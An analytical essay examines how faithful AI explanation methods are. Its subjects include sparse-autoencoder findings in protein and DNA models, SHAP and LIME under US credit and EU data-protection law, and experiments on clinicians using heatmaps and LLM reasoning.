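The abstract compares the 78.9% with the 57.3% and doesn't mention BLASTp, which did slightly better than the version of the SAE method that the abstract describes. BLASTp also failed in a particular way. It found no similar protein for 123 of the enzymes, which apparently counted as errors. On the remaining 851 it was right about

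$$\frac{0.805\times 974}{851}\approx 92\%$$

of the time. The SAE's clearest advantage is on the 123 enzymes with no match, where the on-or-off version had the correct class among its top five guesses 62% of the time. A laboratory could sensibly use BLASTp first and the SAE when BLASTp finds nothing.

The experiments don't include a classifier trained on ESMC-6B's ordinary activations. More than a year earlier, Kantamneni's group had found that this comparison removed SAEs' apparent advantage on language-model tasks. Without it, nobody can tell whether the SAE contributed anything to the accuracy. Hu and colleagues still conclude that sparse features "can match or exceed dense embeddings", meaning those ordinary activations. They also say the method needs no task-specific training, although they trained its final classifier on 3,894 labelled enzymes.

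The explanations rest on GPT-5's descriptions. For hydrolases, a large class of enzymes that use water to break bonds, the most informative feature has a description that fits well: the arrangement of atoms at the active site of many hydrolases. Its mutual information with the class was 0.025. This measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Hydrolases make up a proportion $p=0.226$ of the enzymes, so the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is one is

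$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\approx 0.53$$

The best single feature removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty. Many such features together can make a good classifier, but describing one or two of them gives a very incomplete explanation of its prediction.

The largest number in the abstract is 169,859, the count of protein groups that Hu and colleagues report may be unknown enzymes. They found these groups by searching the names of known protein domains for words such as "hydrolase" and "kinase", without using the SAE features at all. They do say that the candidates are untested and that GPT-5's descriptions may contain errors.

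Hu and colleagues also strengthened an earlier claim. Adams's group had suggested that SAE features could help generate hypotheses. Hu and colleagues wrote that the same study had shown that the features "can uncover mechanistic biological insights beyond what the original model explicitly learned". Adams's group did not claim that, and it is hard to see how an SAE trained only on a model's activations could do it.

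### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious discovery claim comes from Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. These pieces carry traces of the cells they came from, including methylation, a chemical mark that helps control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades, with 7 billion weights, on human DNA sequences and their methylation. The company then trained a second network to combine Pleiades's activations for a person's DNA fragments into one prediction. It trained this network on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

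Goodfire's technical post *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team investigated that prediction. Simple probes could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately from Pleiades's last layer, but not its position in the genome. A probe shows only that the information is there, so the team trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in methylation, although cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to look for tumours.

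Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. The team calculated seven statistics of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They selected measurements from these using each of 100 resampled versions of the training data, and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times. They then predicted the diagnosis from those 11 with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability.

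This classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95) on 25 people from the OPTIMA cohort, a separate group of patients and controls. Such a wide interval is unavoidable with so few people. If 12 of the 25 had the disease, there were $12\times 13=156$ pairs of a patient and a control, and the classifier ranked the patient above the control in about 122 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change 13 pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08.

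The same procedure with methylation gave an AUROC of 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79), and with estimates of which cells the DNA came from, 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78). Goodfire concluded that fragment length generalises better. It may well do so, but the evidence is thin. If the scores for length and methylation are treated as independent, the difference between them is roughly

$$(0.78-0.55)\pm\sqrt{0.195^2+0.25^2}\approx 0.23\pm 0.32$$

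where 0.195 and 0.25 are half the widths of the two intervals. A difference of zero is well within that range. Both classifiers made predictions for the same 25 people, so a calculation from the individual predictions could be more precise. Combining all three kinds of measurement raised the score to 0.84, an improvement that is also small compared with the uncertainty.

Confounders are a more serious problem than chance. The post states that fragment length might track the disease or some aspect of data collection. For example, blood that stands too long before processing picks up long pieces of DNA from dying white cells. If a clinic handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers, a classifier could learn that difference. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person. The ranks stay the same if handling lengthens fragments equally everywhere,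 but they could still change if the effect is stronger in some regions.

The second cohort differed from the first in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in sample collection and sequencing. A quirk of the first cohort would therefore be unlikely to help the classifier in the second, unless both cohorts shared it. The classifier also failed to detect Parkinson's disease in another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.51. If the samples in that dataset had a similar history, this is some evidence that the classifier wasn't relying on a general difference between samples from sick and healthy people.

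### Four accounts of the same result

Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* describes the result more briefly, and the customer page that covers Evo 2 also includes it. The trade magazine GEN also reported on Pleiades, in an article that looks ahead to 2026 and may be older than the technical post. Because the order of these accounts is uncertain, the table compares their wording without assuming that one led to the next.

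| Account | The claim | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, technical post | An "early proof-of-concept" that produced a hypothesis about fragment length | 81 and 25 people, wide intervals, possible confounders, no biological mechanism |
| Goodfire, customer story | The companies "identified a novel class of blood-borne biomarkers" | "If validated"; experiments still under way |
| Goodfire, customer page | The "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model | None |
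| GEN | Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragment patterns can act as a new class of biomarkers | None |

The technical post has a bold title but states its limits clearly. The customer story repeats the most important one, that the biomarkers still need validation. The customer page describes the result as "validated on an independent cohort, outperforming prior biomarker classes", but gives no scores or cohort sizes. Both statements can be true, because the first refers to experiments still in progress and the second to the test on 25 people, but a reader of the customer page can't know this.

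Whether this was the first such finding depends on what counts as reverse-engineering. *AI for Biologists*, a review by Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), describes an earlier case in which researchers simulated deleting genes in the cell model Geneformer. The simulations suggested treatment targets for a heart-muscle disease, and experiments then supported those targets. The researchers queried the model without examining its internal workings, so Goodfire could fairly exclude the case. "Major" is harder to defend, because the classifier's confidence interval starts at 0.56.

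GEN leaves out Goodfire and the SAE, so the finding appears to come straight from the model. Its article also gives an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. That figure is for Pleiades, but a reader could easily take it as support for the fragment patterns. The classifier based on those patterns did not detect Parkinson's disease.

### When an independent test is enough

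Someone could accept every criticism of SAEs and still defend the Alzheimer's result, because it does not matter where a hypothesis comes from if a good test supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, and nobody doubts the structure for that reason. Goodfire's classifier uses only fragment lengths, without Pleiades or the SAE, so fragment length could predict Alzheimer's disease in new patients even if the nine features misrepresent how Pleiades works. The technical post makes a similar argument when it presents interpretability as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first.

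This is right for the claim about patients. The team has to fix the hypothesis before looking at the test data, and the test data must not share the original data's confounders. Judging by the post's description of the procedure, Goodfire met the first condition for its main classifier. Only larger and more varied cohorts can show whether it met the second, and the company says this work is under way.

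The defence does not apply to claims about the model. If a company says that Pleiades has learned the biology of Alzheimer's disease, a successful blood test is weak evidence for that claim, because the model may rely on something else that correlates with fragment length. The test also does not show that the SAE was necessary. Fragment length was already a popular measurement in cancer research, and a team could have compared it with methylation without examining the inside of Pleiades.

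The quality of the explanations also matters when they are the source of many hypotheses. Let $\pi$ be the share of hypotheses that are true, and suppose that a test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. The share of passing hypotheses that are true is

$$\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the hypotheses are true, 94% of those that pass an independent test are true. If only one in twenty is true, the figure falls to 46%, so more than half of the "validated" findings are wrong. Poor explanations are likely to lower $\pi$, the share of hypotheses that are true. They also waste money, since a laboratory can follow up only a few ideas.

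*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing practice of collecting data on a phenomenon, training a model on it and explaining the model's predictions to get scientific hypotheses. For one person in a diabetes dataset, SHAP counted age as raising the predicted risk, while the paper's own method counted age as lowering it. A researcher would get opposite hypotheses from the same prediction, depending on the method. Rawal and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME sometimes produce wrong hypotheses, though they are promoting an alternative and rely partly on cases they built to show the difference.

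The defence works almost completely for InterPLM's Nudix motif example. The claim concerned one protein, a second database confirmed it, and nobody needs to know whether ESM-2 uses the feature. New data narrowed the claim about the prophage feature.

### Which warnings reached the biology papers

When Simon and Zou released their preprint in November 2024, most of the negative results on SAEs did not yet exist. They did mention the available warning, that SAEs trained on randomised language models pick up properties of the data as well as of the model, and tested for it. Adams's group posted their preprint in February 2025 and cited 2024 work by Kantamneni's group as showing that SAE probes can equal or beat ordinary ones. That work appears to be the early, more favourable version of the results. The much more negative version came out in the same month as the Adams preprint, so Adams's group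 could hardly have known about it.

That excuse no longer applied by June 2026. Hu's group cite 26 works, including InterPLM and Adams, but none of the negative results from language models. The main text of *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, doesn't cite those results either. Migliorini's group trained SAEs on Boltz-2, which predicts the structures of proteins bound to other molecules, and scored the features in much the same way as InterPLM. For one of their SAEs, 29% of the concepts had a matching feature, compared with 0.8% for single neurons. But the neurons came from ESM-2, a different model with a different task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of switching models. The group also did not repeat InterPLM's test with shuffled weights.

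Two reviews suggest that the older warning about attention weights has travelled further than the newer one about SAEs. Cai and colleagues tell biologists not to read attention weights as biological mechanisms. In the same sentence, their reservation about SAEs is that researchers have so far applied them to only a few models. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, cautions that attention weights are "correlative, not necessarily causal" and that a match with protein structure does not prove that the model relies on structure. It then credits SAEs with revealing that protein models store concepts in superposition. The same caution applies equally to SAE features matched to a database.

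Some biology papers limit their own claims. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library for DNA models, includes an SAE that links features to biological measurements. Its developers call the tool an initial step "rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery". *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* uses an SAE to look for the parts of small antibodies that help them withstand heat. It reports "candidate" stabilising residues, which are positions in the protein chain that a laboratory could change and test. It also acknowledges that interpreting each feature still depends heavily on manual work by experts.

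## Explanation methods in legal rules and legal practice

A hospital can choose whether to use SHAP, but a bank that refuses someone a loan usually has to give reasons. Lawyers have taken up SHAP and LIME mainly as ways to meet such duties. The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one then has legal consequences. In the United States, a lender breaks the law if it gives a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal.

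### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since 1976 it has also entitled people to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, closes their account or worsens its terms. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reason(s)" and rules out answers such as "you did not reach our minimum score". Under the official interpretations of the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system marks people down for the age of their car, the lender has to tell them so, even if they can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against them.

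A made-up reason defeats both of Congress's purposes in requiring lenders to explain their decisions. Congress expected the requirement to make lenders less inclined to discriminate, and it wanted refused applicants to learn what they could improve or to spot a mistake in their file.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, published Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. The CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a model so complicated that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

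The warning about explanation methods, in the first endnote, contains the most important lesson of the laboratory tests. The agency wrote that lenders may use post-hoc explanations, but that "such explanations approximate models" and lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

The CFPB did not describe how to check whether an explanation is faithful. *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements*, a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, criticized the circular for containing no guidance to help lenders comply. The criticism is fair, since researchers had no agreed test of faithfulness either.

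The CFPB had sounded more encouraging in 2020, when its director of fair lending wrote in a blog post that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility that can be compatible with AI algorithms". According to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm's client note, the agency later added a disclaimer to the post, warning that it described the law incompletely. Few of the scientific papers discussed so far have had a caveat added later where readers will find it.

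### Whether the circular still applies

The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 and a related 2023 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the agency's own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew that day. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

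The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which trains lawyers who act for consumers, pointed out that the CFPB had not criticised any of the documents individually and that their withdrawal left the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations unchanged. The CFPB has since revised Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, and none changes the duty to give reasons. A lender in late 2026 must therefore still give applicants an accurate account of the factors its model used, but the warning about post-hoc explanations no longer has official standing.

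One contrary report, Liput's (2026) *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in a mortgage trade magazine, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026. The column may have confused this with the old circular, which has the same final digits and tells lenders nearly the same thing. A new circular reminding lenders of their burdens would also seem inconsistent with the policy the CFPB announced in 2025 of issuing guidance only where it reduces compliance costs.

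### A probability that income was responsible

In September 2023 the CFPB said in the second of the withdrawn circulars, CFPB (2023), that a lender using a sample refusal form may not tick a reason that doesn't accurately describe why its model refused the applicant. Six months later, in *Interpretable Algorithms as a Potential Solution to CFPB's Guidance* (2024), Goodwin suggested to its clients that lenders could address this by applying LIME or SHAP to find the factors that determined a refusal.

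The firm illustrated this with two loan applications that are identical except for income. The applicant earning $65,000 a year gets the loan and the one earning $50,000 does not. Goodwin wrote, incorrectly, that LIME "will assign a probability (say, 45%) that income is responsible" for the model's behaviour. A small example shows what LIME calculates instead.

Suppose that a model predicts each applicant's chance of repaying from income and payment history, and that the lender requires at least 80%:

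| Income | One missed payment | No missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 60% | 84% |
| $65,000 | 80% | 88% |

Both of Goodwin's applicants have missed one payment, so the model gives them 60% and 80%. LIME would fit its simple formula to thousands of altered versions of the refused application, giving more weight to those closest to the original. With just these four versions, weighted equally, the best-fitting formula is

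$$g = 92 - 12\,L - 16\,M$$

where $L$ is 1 for the lower income and $M$ is 1 for a missed payment. The 12 means that the lower income reduces the predicted chance of repayment by about 12 percentage points, averaged over the altered versions. Income accounts for 12 of the 28 points deducted, or 43%, and perhaps a calculation like this is where a figure such as 45% comes from. But it is a share of some points. It is not the chance that income was responsible, and in Goodwin's example nothing about that is uncertain. The two applications differ only in income, so income explains the whole of the difference between them.

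The formula is also off by 4 points for every applicant in the table. For the applicant with $65,000 and a missed payment, it gives 76%, which would mean a refusal, although the model approved the loan. In its endnote, the CFPB told lenders to look for this kind of error.

SHAP's attributions depend on the reference group. If that group contains all four kinds of applicant in equal numbers, the average is 78%, and the refused applicant is 18 points below it. SHAP attributes 8 of those points to income and 10 to the missed payment. If the reference is instead the applicant who only just passed, the gap is 20 points, all attributed to income because both applicants had missed a payment.

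| Calculation for the refused applicant | Lower income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −12 | −16 |
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | −8 | −10 |
| SHAP, compared with the applicant who just passed | −20 | 0 |

All these calculations are arithmetically correct, but the missed payment is the main reason in two of them and not a reason in the last. The choice of comparison is an old problem in credit law. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, a lender using a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor, may compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. The two comparisons will often give similar lists of reasons. When the factors in a model interact, as they do here, a lender could probably defend either answer.

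In Goodwin's favour, the law requires only the factors and not the numbers, so a lender who misunderstands the 45% may still send a correct letter. The firm also worded its main recommendation carefully, writing that lenders "may be able to" identify their reasons better, and it mentioned "some limitations" of the two methods without naming any. But Goodwin did not tell lenders that these methods only approximate the model, or that lenders have to check the approximation, both of which they would need to know. The CFPB had warned that checking might be impossible for some models, whereas Goodwin wrote that the methods can find the most determinative factors "regardless of the original AI model". The firm had covered the 2022 circular when it came out, so it had access to the warning.

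### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and by then scholars had been arguing for two years about whether it contained a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), thought it would in effect create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. The binding text, in Article 15, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took this to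 mean a general description of the system, not the reasons for one person's result.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if people can use it. Article 22 gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, and they can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone company refused a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which indicated that her credit standing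 was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false. It added that the right would be meaningless if people could not verify what a company told them, because any company could supply incorrect information.

The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the system works and the result it produced. Much like Selbst and Powles, it based this conclusion on the need to contest decisions. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. Goodwin's refused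 applicant, for example, might be told that an income of $65,000 would have been sufficient.

The European judgment and the American interpretations both use the word "actually", and in both it amounts to requiring faithfulness. The European duty also requires an explanation that an ordinary person can follow, and an explanation can meet one requirement but not the other. For example, a sentence about income is easy to follow, but it leaves out the other change that would have reversed the refusal, not having missed a payment. The Court did not choose between explanation methods. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which will weigh the interests of both sides.

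Even this judgment changed when a law firm summarised it. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) opens by telling companies that they must provide "detailed information on the data and formulas". That resembles the list from the Vienna court's expert, who wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a year's worth of comparable scores. The Court of Justice held that a formula alone is not an explanation, though it did not forbid companies to disclose one. A company that followed the summary to the letter could therefore send its customers a formula without an explanation.

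### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, or nearly so. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that the Court of Justice, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, extended this to credit scores on which a third party "draws strongly". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also applies when a person makes the decision using an AI system's output. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. These uses include credit scoring, recruitment, education and the courts.

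On a plain reading, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. That date appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an online copy of the Act that predates this year's amendments. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, then postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the delay until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

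A lender could still dispute whether the Article 86 right to an explanation has any practical effect before December 2027. The article concerns "high-risk" systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed until then. The duty of developers to give their customers the information they need to interpret a system's output is also postponed, so an organisation might owe explanations of a system before its developer has to provide that information. A court or the European Commission will have to say whether the right has practical effect in the meantime.

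### The GDPR in medical papers

Medical papers sometimes cite the GDPR as requiring an explanation of any algorithmic decision in patient care. This claim presents heatmaps as a legal necessity, but it omits most of the conditions. Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A radiologist who looks at an X-ray, reads the classifier's output and writes the report is still making the decision. The SCHUFA judgment might extend Article 22 to a hospital that follows a triage score almost automatically, but it does not extend the article to every algorithm on a ward.

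The GDPR is in one way stricter than those papers suggest about fully automated decisions that use health data. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, and providing an explanation does not lift the prohibition. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover most diagnostic software, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and the Act deals with medical devices under Annex I.

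Some authors described the GDPR more carefully. In *What do we need to build explainable AI systems for the medical domain?*, Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) expected it to make black-box methods difficult to use in business, but added that it did not create an obligation to explain everything all the time. The broader claim about the GDPR leaves out a condition, as the heart-ablation paper does when it cites the randomisation tests. In both cases the original text is easy to find, and the missing condition would have weakened the case for the citing paper's method.

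Even if the medical version were right, a legal duty to explain would not be evidence that Grad-CAM satisfies it. If the law requires an account of what the system actually did, the duty makes the evidence on faithfulness more important.

### When the two sides want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that methods such as LIME and SHAP are altogether unsuited to these legal duties. The argument starts from the interests of the people involved. A developer explaining a model to a colleague to find a bug wants the truth, as does the colleague, but a bank explaining a refusal wants it to stand, while the applicant wants grounds to challenge it.

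The bank also chooses the model, the explanation method and the settings. Different reasonable choices produce different explanations of the same decision, and there is no agreed correct answer to check them against. The bank can therefore pick the most convenient explanation without lying. In the example above, a bank that prefers not to discuss income could compare the applicant with everybody and put the missed payment first.

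They argue that an independent examiner would not make the explanation useful. An examiner who can't run the model can't check what the bank says about it, while one with full access can test the model for discrimination directly and doesn't need the explanation.

A regulator could take the choice away from the bank by prescribing the method and the reference group in advance, as the interpretations of Regulation B partly do for scorecards. Cryptography can then help with enforcement. In *ExpProof*, Chhavi Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) accept that explanations fail when interests conflict and propose a remedy based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank would commit to a particular model, then prove that it had correctly run a version of LIME on that model, while keeping the model secret.

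This would stop a bank from inventing an explanation or swapping models between the decision and the letter. It would not make LIME's formula more accurate, and it might not stop the attack by Slack and colleagues. A bank could commit to a model that hides its use of race from LIME, then give a valid proof that LIME detected no problem.

The weakest step in the argument concerns the examiner. Testing a model on thousands of applicants can reveal discrimination, but it won't show one applicant which entry in her file to correct. If the missed payment in the example belongs to somebody else with the same name, the applicant needs to learn that a missed payment counted against her, and even an imperfect list of factors may be enough for that. Bordt and colleagues' argument is stronger for the American law's other purpose, preventing discrimination, to which direct testing is better suited. However,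 the test results are less useful to applicants now that the revised Regulation B no longer recognises claims based only on a policy's unequal effects.

Rudin's case for simple models is strongest for tabular data such as credit records. Using these models could resolve the conflict while keeping the duty to explain. A scorecard calculates its result directly from the points, so nobody has to validate the accuracy of a second model that explains it. The bank still has to choose a comparison, but the applicant can see the points and dispute that choice.

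In a lawsuit, the opposing side may obtain access to the model and hire its own expert. US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires whoever offers expert testimony to show that it probably results from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Two experts could each present a correct SHAP chart for the refused applicant, one attributing the refusal mainly to income and the other to the missed payment. Showing that the software calculates Shapley values correctly would not settle their disagreement, because the judge would still have to ask which chart's comparison fits the legal question and whether either chart describes the model well enough to answer it.

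### Explaining predictions of court judgments

Researchers have also applied these methods to legal texts, training models to predict court decisions from descriptions of the facts. Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, used a network with attention and highlighted the passages that received the largest weights. The network could predict decisions, but in an experiment with 61 people, the highlighting did not demonstrably make them faster or more accurate at deciding cases themselves.

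Other teams have compared the highlighted text with passages chosen by lawyers. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (*ILDC for CJPE*, 2021) collected about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India. Their best model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, compared with 94% for legal experts. To explain the model's predictions, they hid parts of the text and observed how the output changed, much as others had covered patches of an image. The passages that most affected the model's output differed significantly from those the experts chose.

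When a model's explanation disagrees with legal experts, either the explanation is unfaithful or the model uses something an expert would ignore. The same is true of a heatmap that misses the lesion on an X-ray. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found evidence that the model was using such information. Using legal expertise, they identified information that predicted the outcomes but had no legal relevance, and trained a model not to rely on it. Its explanations then agreed better with the experts' choices. Retraining makes the evidence more persuasive, as it did for the doctor-and-nurse classifier of Selvaraju's group.

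The lawyers' choices are an uncertain standard. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), Xu, Santosh and colleagues asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the facts that bore on the outcome of cases at the same court. The specialists agreed only weakly, mostly because the task left the legal context too vague, and the models agreed with them only to a limited extent. A radiologist outlines something physically present in the patient, whereas two competent lawyers can read the same facts and disagree about which ones decide the case. A model's failure to match one lawyer is therefore weak evidence that its explanation is unfaithful.

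## Experiments on how readers use explanations and caveats

A lost caveat does harm only if someone would have acted differently after reading it. Fairly few experiments have measured people's decisions at all. One is Branting's experiment with legal cases, in which highlighted passages did not demonstrably help people decide. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found only 82 suitable user studies. The most useful experiments include cases where the model is wrong, because that is when an explanation is supposed to protect the patient.

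### Heatmaps that pointed at the fault

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73%. They assessed the next six with a model's predictions and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

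Some of the models were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, as one of the researchers explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Another heatmap drew attention to low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The changes from the baseline, in percentage points, were:

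| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, but Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had made the faults obvious and expected people to notice them.

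The heatmaps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, so unfaithful heatmaps can't explain this result. A standard warning that heatmaps may not reflect the model would not have helped, and might have given clinicians a reason to dismiss the only sign that something was wrong. They lacked the habit of rejecting a prediction when the heatmap highlighted an irrelevant area. The participants were not the people best placed to have that habit. The researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might understand the explanations better, and that a web survey differs from a hospital ward.

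### Liking an explanation and being protected by it

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 that measured it properly. More trust is a poor result when the model is wrong, but only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the model in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

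The review's figures for diagnosis look better, with positive effects in 23 of 34 studies, but some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the heatmap's contribution was not significant. Comparing only the first and last stages would wrongly credit the heatmap with the 5.2 points gained from the prediction.

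Two more of the better-designed studies had discouraging results. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. In the other, with 28 clinicians working on breast cancer, more elaborate explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses worse. Both studies were small, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies in their review at high risk of bias, mostly because so few clinicians took part.

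### Trials that found a benefit

Written explanations produced the clearest recent benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching series. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

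Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors". Their data on wrong advice don't support this very well:

| Form of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both right and wrong explanations. People who saw step-by-step reasoning did much better than people who saw the list, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw a plain diagnosis. The advantage of reasoning over a plain diagnosis came mainly from cases where the advice was right. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, instead of 15, and that extra case could account for up to 5 percentage points.

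A regression that accounted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning's advantage was no longer statistically significant, but this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists do better with this kind of output than with no advice, but it leaves open whether the reasoning helps them catch mistakes. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 reached its diagnosis by the steps it wrote down, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research finding that such explanations can be unfaithful.

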